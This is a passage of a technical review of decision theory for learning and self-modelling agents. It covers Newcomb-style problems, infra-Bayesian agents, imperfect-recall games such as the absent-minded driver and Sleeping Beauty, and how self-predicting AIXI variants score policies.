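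The apparent conflict with Kosoy arises from different assumptions about what the predictor knows of the agent's random choices. Alexander and colleagues use agents whose identically trained copies act identically, even when they explore. A learner that tries taking both boxes therefore finds box B empty, and its experience supports taking one box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor can't foresee individual random choices, so experimenting makes taking both boxes look better. Kosoy's claim is too broad for this second kind of predictor.

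A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies. The actions it keeps taking must do equally well, but its estimates for other actions can stay wrong. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, including always taking one box.

Value-based learning can also lead to the best policy. In *Death in Damascus*, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in and is waiting there. Bell and colleagues tested a version in which the agent gets 10 for avoiding Death, 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo and 0 for meeting Death in Damascus. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5p and Damascus is worth 10p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, worth about 6.67.

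They tested learners that favour actions with higher estimates but choose partly at random, with the randomness decreasing over time. A run counted as a success if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. An agent that always went to Aleppo would earn only 5. They did 20,000 runs at each of a range of rates of decrease, and 510,000 at each of the rates they examined most closely. The learners reliably found the best policy if the randomness decreased slowly enough.

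In other games the learners don't seem to settle. In one, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses its moves with the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. While the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks better. Once the agent has switched to paper, scissors looks better, and so on. Bell and colleagues plotted five runs for each of two kinds of learner. The learners that explored at a constant 1% rate kept switching, with each cycle longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that neither kind converges in this game.

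The only ratifiable policy here is to play each option a third of the time, which earns −3 on average. This is the worst possible policy, and playing rock every time would earn 0 because every round would be a draw. A ratifiable policy is therefore not necessarily a good one. As an alternative, Bell and colleagues mention learners that estimate the value of whole policies rather than separate actions. Earlier work found that such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider.

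### Hoang's boxes and the linearity of AIXI's value

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a problem in which the response is discontinuous and every policy takes bad actions most of the time.

Hoang separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part uses only the laws of probability, and it gives each possible decision a positive probability because it can't condition on an event with probability zero. A decision is "counterfactually bad" if the expected reward given some other decision is higher. Hoang proves that, for any n, there is a problem with n options in which every such agent gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a counterfactually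 bad decision.

The proof uses n opaque boxes, only one of which holds a prize of 1. The predictor has the same prior and data as the agent, so it can calculate the probability the agent gives to choosing each box. It puts the prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n. Such a box always exists, because n probabilities that sum to 1 can't all be greater than 1/n. The agent can do the same calculation and work out where the prize is, but it still gives a probability of at most 1/n to choosing that box.

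If the agent chooses among three boxes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the predictor puts the prize in box 2. If the agent reacts by changing the probabilities to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the prize is in box 1. No policy is ratifiable, because the agent would have to choose the prize box with certainty, and the predictor never puts the prize in a box that the agent is certain to choose. Choosing each box with probability 1/3 is still optimal, and wins a third of the time. An updateless agent that understood the predictor could pick this policy, even though two of its three possible choices would miss the prize.

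Hoang explains why the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI. In AIXI's framework, the expected reward from an action doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to take it. For a single decision, a policy's score is therefore

Σ π(a) · Q(a), summed over the actions a

where Q(a) is the expected reward from a and stays the same when π changes. This is a linear function of the probabilities, which is why no mixture of actions can beat the best single action. For a longer life, the same holds if π is read as a probability distribution over complete plans. In Hoang's problem Q depends on π, and the score is no longer linear.

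AIXI avoids the theorem only because its model leaves out this kind of predictor. A computable agent of the same type would still lose to one. It would give each box a fixed chance of holding the prize and choose the most likely one. A predictor that could work out this choice would put the prize in another box. The agent would then win nothing, while choosing at random would win a third of the time. Hoang also notes that critics consider AIXI's framework unrealistic because a real agent is part of a world in which others can analyse it.

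### When the forecast affects what the agent sees first

The encoding that works for standard Newcomb requires the reward to come after the action. In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees the contents of box B before it chooses. An action-only environment must assign a single probability, f, to the agent seeing a full box, because a later action can't change the probability of an earlier percept. Once the agent has seen a full box, it takes both boxes, because doing so pays $1,000 more for any value of f.

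In reality f depends on the agent's policy. An agent that takes both boxes will see about one full box in a hundred and learn that f is 0.01. This estimate is accurate for the policy it follows, but the agent can't learn from it how a different policy would change f.

The coin game has the same difficulty, because the payment after heads depends on an action the agent would have taken after tails. In the 2019 discussion, Kosoy said that this dependence isn't in a learning agent's space of models and that it is unclear how any agent could learn it from observation. Kosoy suggested letting the agent make binding commitments. A commitment is an action, so the agent could observe how the predictor responds to it. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew enough, and Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a finite time.

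Kosoy's objection seems right for a single coin game, but an agent might learn a workable substitute over a long series of games. If it rarely changes what it does after tails, then the hypothesis "heads pays $1,000 if the agent refused the last time it saw tails" will fit nearly all of its experience. That hypothesis is action-only, and a patient agent that believed it would refuse the $10. The agent would need to consider hypotheses about its past behaviour, as AIXI does, but many practical learners respond only to their current observation.

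Alexander and colleagues tested such learners in a similar environment, *Tempting Button*. A quarter of the rooms contain a button, and the agent's reward there is 1 if it pushes the button and −1 if it doesn't. In a room with no button, the environment simulates the agent to determine whether it would push one, and the reward is −1 if it would and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent in a room with a button always gets more reward by pushing it, but always pushing averages −0.5 per room, while never pushing averages 0.5.

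Four standard learners played for 100,000 steps, with five repetitions:

| Learner | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

An agent that pushed at random would average 0, so all four learned to do worse than chance. Alexander and colleagues explain that the agent receives the penalty in rooms where its actual action makes no difference. It can't connect the penalty with pushing buttons unless it considers what it would do elsewhere.

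They also tried changing only how agents behave at histories they can never reach. Their "reality check" makes an agent look through its history for any action it wouldn't have taken. If the agent finds one, it repeats its first action from then on. This change makes no difference in an action-only environment, because a real history never contains such an action. But across 25 environments that simulate the agent, together with versions that reverse the rewards, the average score rose from 0.540 to 0.572 for Q-learning, from 0.517 to 0.607 for DQN, from 0.615 to 0.637 for A2C and from 0.070 to 0.333 for PPO.

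The reason seems to be that the change simplifies the simulated behaviour, which makes the environment easier to predict. The scores are weaker evidence of how well an agent understands itself. A very simple agent, which repeats the first available action that has never led to a penalty, scored 0.757 without the change, higher than all four learners. Alexander and colleagues take this as a sign that the test environments are unsophisticated.

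### How infra-Bayesian agents handle predictors

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. A world that contains a predictor of the agent is one example. As Kosoy explains in an interview on the podcast AXRP, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it includes every average of its members. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" contains every distribution in which this is certain, whatever the probabilities of the odd-numbered bits. The agent has a prior over such sets and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward.

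Planning for the worst case led the agent with the urn to switch its bet from black to red after hearing "not yellow", because conditioning each prior separately dropped the 9 it would have won on yellow. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps those winnings by adding them to the offset, b. It also gives each distribution in the set a scale, λ, and values a plan at

λ × (expected reward under the distribution) + b

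An observation multiplies λ by the probability of that observation. After "not yellow", the urn agent has:

| Urn | Scale | Offset from yellow | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, black, black | 1 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| red, black, yellow | 2/3 | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| red, yellow, yellow | 1/3 | 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Worst case | | | 6 | 3 |

These are the same totals as before the draw, so the agent still bets on black. A final step rescales all the values in the same way, which doesn't change their order. Kosoy points out that, unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done if the observation had been different.

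To represent a predictor, the agent uses a set of environments that covers every forecast the predictor might make. It also assumes that if its action ever proves the forecast wrong, it receives an infinite reward. This sounds absurd, but it can't conflict with anything the agent observes, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. In standard Newcomb it gives:

| Policy | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
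|---|---|---|---|
| take only B | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| take both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case is always a correct forecast, so the agent takes one box. In a later version of the theory, an incorrect forecast leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents a contradiction and has the same effect.

Every environment in this set is action-only, since each one fixes the forecast and gives reward according to the action. The dependence on policy comes from taking the worst case, because the worst environment changes with the policy. The infra-Bayesian agent can therefore represent something that AIXI's mixture can't, since a minimum of linear scores is generally not linear, while the average AIXI takes over its environments is.

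The same method works in the coin game. Tails would always expose a false forecast, so the worst case is again a correct forecast, and the agent refuses the $10. Kosoy says that in repeated games of this kind, the agent converges to the payoff of the best policy chosen in advance if its prior includes the right hypothesis.

But the method fails in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Suppose the agent would take only box B if it saw that B was full, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes. The predictor leaves B empty, so the agent never sees a full box and never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. The worst case for this policy is $1,000, the same as for always taking both, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. The problem violates a condition Kosoy calls pseudocausality, which requires that outcomes never depend on what the agent would do in a situation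 that has zero probability.

A little noise fixes this. If box B is sometimes full regardless of the forecast, a false forecast has some chance of being exposed, and any positive chance of an infinite reward rules out the false forecast as the worst case. The agent can also add the noise itself by occasionally taking an action it didn't intend. Kosoy finds this "a little hacky", though learning agents often need some randomness anyway to explore.

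### A finite implementation

Aryal and colleagues turned part of this theory into a working agent. It stores its beliefs as a finite list of scaled and offset distributions. It keeps only the corners of the set, which are enough to calculate the worst case. It can average hypotheses when it has probabilities for them, or keep them all as possibilities when it doesn't. At each step, it scores a grid of policies by their worst-case value, picks the best, draws an action from that policy and updates its beliefs.

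With a single distribution in the set, the agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian, and it did so exactly in four tests with two-armed bandits (slot machines with unknown odds). In another test, the chance of a reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would do the same, as the paper acknowledges, but one with a different prior might not.

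In a third bandit problem, the world could be safe or risky. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a risky world the better arm also had a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less reward an agent got than someone who knew the true world would get by following the best policy.

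| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian with a prior of 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its caution made it lose about 39 more than a Bayesian with the right prior.

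None of these bandits contained a predictor. The Newcomb test did, but the agent knew from the start how the forecast depended on its policy, so it didn't have to learn that the predictor existed or use the infinite-reward device to represent it. Any agent that scored whole policies with the same rule would have made the same choices. The implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, no changing state and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step planning to future work, so they haven't yet tested the agent in a game like the coin game, where it would see tails before deciding whether to refuse the $10.

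## What changes when copies of the agent exist?

The two evaluations can also disagree when nothing in the environment predicts the agent, if the agent's policy runs in more than one place. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives some examples. Many people may deploy the same program in different settings, or a recommendation system may run on a large number of phones that can't contact each other during the day. Each instance acts without knowing what the others have seen, but one policy determines what they all do.

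### One policy in several places

In an action-only environment, the agent reaches any given history at most once, so the policy's action probability at that history appears at most once as a factor in the probability of a run. If two copies both see the history, their action probabilities come from the same entry in the policy, and that entry appears twice in the probability of the run.

Suppose two copies with identical histories must each choose A or B, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. If the policy chooses A with probability q and each copy randomises independently, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is zero for both deterministic policies and highest at q = 1/2, where each copy's expected payoff is $5. In an action-only environment, by contrast, no mixture of actions can beat the best single action.

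Tewolde and colleagues show that the expected reward in such problems is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, so it can contain their squares and products. Its degree is at most the number of decisions the agent makes in one run. They also show the converse, that every polynomial is the expected reward of some such problem.

This makes the best policy much harder to find. An agent with perfect memory can work backwards from its last decision, but here a single entry in the policy may govern both an early decision and a late one. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even if the policy has only one entry and the agent makes very few decisions in a run, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

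### Psy-Kosh's problem

The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised a puzzle with this structure but no predictor, memory loss or duplication. In the version given in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people who want to help the same charity sit in separate rooms while somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a decider, and if it lands tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the charity gets $100 on heads or $1,000 on tails. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

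The ten people have the same goal and information, so suppose they all use the same policy. One commenter notes that the problem is then mathematically equivalent to one where the coin determines how many copies of a person exist.

Before the toss, a policy of saying yea is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550, and one of saying nay is worth 700. Suppose one of the ten, Ann, learns that she is a decider. She is nine times as likely to be a decider on tails as on heads, so she gives tails a probability of 0.9. Yea then seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910, while nay is still worth 700.

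Ann can value yea at $910 only if she assumes that on tails the other eight deciders will also say yea. To compare that with $700 for nay, she must also assume that they would all say nay if she did. If she instead takes their answers as fixed, the values depend on what those answers are. If the others will say nay, yea is worth $10, because it brings $100 on heads and nothing on tails, while nay is worth $700. If the others will say yea, yea is worth $910 and nay only $70.

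Ann has some reason to think the answers go together, since everyone is reasoning about the same problem in the same way. But then they also go together when she is not a decider:

| Coin | Ann's status | Probability | Donation under yea | Donation under nay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | decider | 0.45 | 1,000 | 700 |
| heads | decider | 0.05 | 100 | 700 |
| tails | not a decider | 0.05 | 1,000 | 700 |
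| heads | not a decider | 0.45 | 100 | 700 |

Ann's calculation uses only the first two rows, where switching everyone's policy from nay to yea changes the score from the start by 135 − 30 = 105. In the last two rows, the switch changes it by 15 − 270 = −255. The total change is −150, which lowers the score from 700 to 550. The −255 is a side effect like the one in the coin game, but it is caused by other people who share Ann's policy instead of by a predictor. *SUDT*, a LessWrong post on updateless choice with copies, accordingly treats Psy-Kosh's problem as a type of counterfactual mugging.

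The answer depends both on what Ann thinks her choice settles and on whether she updates:

| What Ann's answer settles | Scored after she learns that she is a decider | Scored from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| only her own answer, with the others saying nay | nay is better by 690 | nay is better by 345 |
| every decider's answer | yea is better by 210 | nay is better by 150 |

In the first row, updating only changes the scale. The cases in which Ann isn't a decider contribute the same amount whatever she would have said, so the equation for edits holds, with 0.5 as the probability that she is a decider. In the second row, the contribution of those cases depends on her choice, and updating leaves them out. Updating therefore causes the disagreement in this problem, but only if Ann also treats her answer as determining everyone else's.

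A commenter in the thread keeps the update but divides the credit, so on tails Ann and the eight other deciders each count only a ninth of the donation. Yea is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110, and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140. These are a fifth of 550 and 700. The update gave tails nine times the weight of heads because tails has nine times as many deciders, and dividing the credit cancels that factor.

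When each decider takes the others' answers as fixed, the best policy is also stable, but a bad one can be too. If everyone expects everyone else to say yea, each decider does best by saying yea, and the charity averages $550. Moving gradually towards nay doesn't help, because nine independent deciders who each say yea half the time almost never agree, and the charity averages only about $202. The agent that bet after looking at a light could get stuck similarly, at 6 when 6.6 was available, but it could escape by choosing its later bets first. Ann and the others answer simultaneously, so they have no later decision to start from.

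### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can have the same effect as copying. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (worth 0) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

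In an older interpretation of such problems, from the mathematician John Isbell, the decision maker is an organisation whose agents all follow the same instructions. The driver could then be two copies, one at each intersection, with the second acting only if the first continues.

If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing earns 1 and always exiting earns 0, so the driver does better by randomising.

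Now suppose he follows this plan and reaches an intersection. He reaches the first on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three of every five intersections he meets are first ones. He therefore gives the first a probability of 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein let him reconsider p using this belief, which gives him an expected payoff of

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

The maximum is now at p = 1/3, where the expression equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. The driver wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing, since he always knew that he would reach an intersection. If he continued with probability 1/3 at every intersection, his average payoff would be only 1.

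The calculation assumes that the new p applies at the present intersection and any later one, but not at an earlier one. If the driver is at the second intersection, he got there under the old plan, and his belief of 0.6 that he is at the first also comes from that plan. If he always continued with probability 1/3, on average three out of four intersections he reached would be the first one. The only plan he would not revise under this calculation is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an average payoff of about 1.19.

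Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but there is no inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote the central step of their argument, which is that a driver at one intersection can determine the action only there, "and not at the other intersection". He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other intersection fixed at 2/3 and compare

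exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two actions are worth the same, so he has no reason to change how often he takes each, and the plan stands.

The tie occurs because the driver has to change the probability of continuing at both intersections together, and the best plan is the point where the effects of the two changes cancel. If the probabilities were separate numbers, p₁ and p₂, the score from the start would be p₁(4 − 3p₂). When both equal 2/3, a small increase in p₁ raises the score at a rate of 2, and a small increase in p₂ lowers it at the same rate.

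Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper proves that the best plan always passes this test. Tewolde and colleagues show that a policy passes exactly when the prior score meets the usual first-order conditions for a maximum at that policy. Policies other than the best plan can also meet those conditions, such as saying yea in Psy-Kosh's problem. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also describes the calculation as a first-order approximation that can be unreasonable for large changes. For example, exiting and continuing both score 1.6, so the driver seems to lose nothing by exiting for certain, but if he does so at both intersections he gets 0.

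The 1.6 looks odd because the driver expected only 4/3 at the start. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) point out in *The Forgetful Passenger* that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information. At the start, the driver's chance of ending up in the disastrous area is 1/3. At an intersection, he puts it at only 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, because longer trips pass more intersections and so account for more of the times he is at one. He would therefore refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop, although he would have considered it fair at the start.

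Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded by the reply. They ask why the driver should believe that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They also object to assuming that he can randomise. If he can't, no plan passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test. His best plan is then to continue at both intersections, but on reaching one he would think he was equally likely to be at either, so exiting would be worth 2 and continuing 1. If he planned to exit instead, he would know he was at the first intersection and would prefer to continue and exit at the next.

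A LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* raises the same difficulty and asks why the driver shouldn't just remember or recompute the plan he made at the start. Following that plan is the updateless solution, which doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein call keeping to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they take no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

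Unlike in Psy-Kosh's problem, the disagreement here can't come from ruling out possibilities, because every trip reaches an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver and Aumann's driver have the same belief, 0.6, and reach different conclusions only because one thinks his choice also governs a later intersection.

### Two numbered copies

Copies don't always do well, even if each takes account of what its choice implies about the others. Wei Dai showed this in February 2010 with an example that led to the repaired version of updateless decision theory. The example changes the two-copy game with the $10 prizes by numbering the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number, and each still gets $10 only if the two choose differently.

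Suppose copy 1 looks for the best answer to the input "1". If it assumes that copy 2 will give the same answer, A and B are both worth nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 will give the opposite answer, A and B are both worth $10, so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, similarly observes that identical agents' belief that they will decide alike is self-fulfilling, while a belief that they will decide differently leads them to decide alike.

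Comparing whole policies solves the problem:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best. If both copies go through the policies in the same order and keep the first of the two, they choose the same policy, and each carries out its own part. The shared order matters because if each copy picked one of the two at random, they would pick different ones half the time and then get nothing. An agent alone in an action-only environment can break ties however it likes.

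Under the first version, the copies could choose correctly without comparing policies if they were given suitable beliefs. Copy 1 would believe that answering A leads to the prize, and copy 2 would believe that answering B does. But whoever supplied those beliefs would already have chosen the second row of the table.

This failure comes entirely from evaluating one response at a time, not from updating. Both copies exist for certain, so learning one's number rules out no possible world, and each copy knows which one it is.

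Numbering his two selves would help the driver too. The economist Itzhak Gilboa models him as two agents, each equally likely to reach the first intersection. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, they average 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which beats 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the original driver can't do this because he can't tell his two selves apart.

### The probability of being each copy

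An updating agent that doesn't know which copy it is must assign a probability to being each one. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

"Halfers" answer 1/2, since she knew she would wake and has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer 1/3, since only one in three wakings follows heads. In Armstrong's account, halfers use the self-sampling assumption, which keeps each world's ordinary probability and treats the agent as a random observer within that world. Thirders use the self-indication assumption, which treats the agent as a random member of all possible observers.

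The driver gets 0.6 by counting intersections, as a thirder would. A halfer counts trips instead. A third of trips end at the first intersection, and the other two thirds reach both. The halfer splits the probability of these longer trips evenly between the two intersections, so the probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she cares about her total winnings. If the price is £x, always buying loses her £x on heads and gains her £2(1 − x) on tails, when she wakes twice. Before the toss, the expected value of this policy is £(1 − 1.5x), so she should buy at any price below about 67p.

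The next table compares this with updating agents. A causal agent counts only the effect of its present act. An evidential agent treats that act as settling what it does on every occasion, which is also why it cooperates with its exact twin in the prisoner's dilemma. For the driver, the table shows the probability of continuing that each agent would choose if it started from the best plan.

| Agent | Highest price for the coupon | Driver's probability of continuing |
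|---|---|---|
| updateless | 67p | 2/3 |
| thirder, causal | 67p | indifferent, so 2/3 can stand |
| thirder, evidential | 80p | about 0.53 |
| halfer, causal | 50p | 1 |
| halfer, evidential | 67p | 2/3 |

Two of the four updating agents match the updateless one. Armstrong notes that evidential halfers and causal thirders generally make the same decisions, so we can't tell from Beauty's behaviour which probability she holds.

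The evidential thirder mistakenly counts the second waking twice. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes this error in a similar problem, where the number of wakings on tails affects the calculation once through the probability of 2/3 and again through the doubled payoff. If the coupon costs 75p, this agent buys it and loses an average of 12.5p per experiment. The causal halfer doesn't count the second waking at all, so at 60p it turns down the coupon, which would earn it an average of 10p per experiment.

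In these cases, neither belief is wrong by the standard of the prior score as long as it fits the agent's view of its own influence. Schwarz argues in *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders. A halfer does avoid it if their choice governs both intersections and their beliefs change with the policy under consideration. But a halfer who reconsiders as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does, keeping a credence of 2/3 in being at the first intersection and changing only present and later behaviour, would change their probability of continuing from 2/3 to 5/12.

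Tewolde and colleagues prove that the best policy is stable for both causal thirders and evidential halfers in every problem with one agent and imperfect memory. In the coupon problem, each purchase adds its own amount to the total, so a causal thirder always finds the best policy. In the driver's problem and Psy-Kosh's, the value of one decision depends on the others, so a causal thirder is sure to keep the best policy if it already follows it, but may not find it otherwise. An evidential halfer finds the best policy in the driver's problem because a single policy entry governs both intersections and the agent chooses that entry as a whole. When a policy has several entries, an evidential halfer can also settle on an inferior policy that no change to a single entry would improve.

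Psy-Kosh's problem is harder for halfers than its copied version. In the copied version, heads creates one copy and tails creates nine, all deciders, and a halfer gives tails a probability of 0.5. If she thinks her answer determines everyone's, she correctly calculates expected values of 550 for yea and 700 for nay. But in the original problem, all ten people exist whichever way the coin lands. A halfer who might have been any of them must treat "I am a decider" as ordinary evidence and raise the probability of tails to 0.9. An evidential halfer then says yea, like an evidential thirder. She avoids this only if she regards herself as a random decider rather than a random one of the ten people, and Armstrong notes that choosing such a reference class can seem arbitrary.

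An updateless agent needs to know how the copies' rewards combine, but not the probability of being each copy. If Beauty cares about the average winnings of her wakings instead of the total, the policy of buying, evaluated at the start, is worth 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x, so she should pay no more than 50p. Armstrong shows that purely selfish copies may pay up to either price, depending on how they define the self they care about. AIXI's formula contains only one stream of rewards, so it doesn't specify how to combine the rewards of several copies.

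## Which evaluation do AIXI variants that model themselves use?

AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its own actions as inputs. Researchers have proposed several variants that predict both. Such an agent can treat its own actions as evidence, so it can take into account that another agent tends to act as it does. In most of the proposals, however, the agent still scores its options after updating on what it has seen, so predicting its own actions isn't enough to make it keep the plan it would have made at the start.

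### Three ways to score a policy

Work on decision theories for such agents had mostly covered single decisions until 2015, when Everitt and colleagues extended it to agents that act repeatedly. Their agent has a model, μ, that assigns probabilities to a hidden state s, the agent's own actions and its percepts. The hidden state can influence both the actions and the percepts. In Newcomb's problem, s is whether box B is full.

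Suppose the agent is at history h, is considering action a, and would follow policy π afterwards. It can predict its next percept e in three ways:

| Value | Probability of the next percept | What counts as evidence about s, besides h |
|---|---|---|
| action-evidential | μ(e given h and a) | the next action |
| policy-evidential | μ(e given h, a, and later actions that follow π) | the next action and all later ones |
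| causal | μ(e given h and do(a)) | nothing |

Here do(a) means that something outside the model sets the action, so the action carries no information about s. Under all three definitions, a policy's value is the expected reward in the next percept plus the value from the next history onward.

There is no separate policy-causal value. If the agent intervenes on every action its policy prescribes, the probability of the next percept is a sum over the hidden state and over all later percepts. The probabilities of the later percepts sum to one and drop out, which leaves

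Σ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a), summed over the hidden states s

This is also the result of intervening on a alone.

The action-evidential and causal models each assign the next percept a single probability given the history and action, whatever the policy does elsewhere. Both agents in effect plan in an action-only environment, so the proof applies to them: the policy with the best value at the start remains best at every history it can reach. This is not guaranteed for a policy-evidential agent, because its prediction of the next percept depends on what it would do later.

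### The kitten and the doctor

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. An infected agent pets a kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting doesn't cause infection. Petting has a utility of 1 and the illness has a utility of −10. In a single decision, an evidential agent values petting at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting at −2, so it doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it does.

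In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. If it doesn't go, a healthy agent always meets a kitten. An infected agent meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill immediately. An agent that skips the doctor faces these possibilities:

| Outcome | Probability in the model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| infected, falls ill without meeting a kitten | 0.40 | −10 |
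| infected, meets a kitten, doesn't pet it | 0.02 | −10 |
| infected, meets a kitten, pets it | 0.08 | −9 |
| healthy, doesn't pet the kitten | 0.40 | 0 |
| healthy, pets the kitten | 0.10 | 1 |

An action-evidential agent that meets a kitten expects −0.48 if it leaves the kitten alone and −3.44 if it pets the kitten. The agent therefore plans to leave the kitten alone, so skipping the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) ≈ −4.29. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the agent goes. A causal agent would pet the kitten and values skipping the doctor at −4.4, so it also goes.

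Before any kitten appears, a policy-evidential agent knows that it wouldn't pet one, and it takes this as evidence that it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues calculate that skipping the doctor is then worth about −3.5, so this agent stays at home.

That number depends on how the calculation conditions on a policy, which means keeping only the histories that fit it. Deleting the two petting rows from the table removes 0.10 of probability from the healthy cases and only 0.08 from the infected cases, so the agent should consider infection slightly more likely. Skipping the doctor would then be worth −4.2/0.82 = −5.1, and the agent would go to the doctor. The published figure instead counts the first row at half its probability, apparently because the calculation gives the sick agent an extra choice that affects nothing and keeps only the histories in which it chooses "no".

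The agent could instead condition on the fact that it would leave a kitten alone if it met one. Its probability of infection would then fall to 0.2, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. This fits the story better, but it treats a disposition as evidence, whereas the formal definition uses only the actions in a history.

The causal definition also has an odd consequence, because delaying a reward can make the causal agent behave like an evidential agent. All three agents treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state. Suppose that in the single-decision problem the illness arrives one step after the petting. The causal agent calculates the later reward using the beliefs it will have by then, which include the evidence from petting. It values petting at 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7 and not petting at −2, so it doesn't pet the kitten. AIXI avoids this because its action probabilities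 cancel out of its beliefs.

### Newcomb with looking

In another of their examples, the agent can look into box B before choosing between one box and two. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Everitt and colleagues calculate the value of every policy at the start, in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| look, take only B | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
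| look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| don't look, take only B | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| look, take only B if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| look, take only B if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

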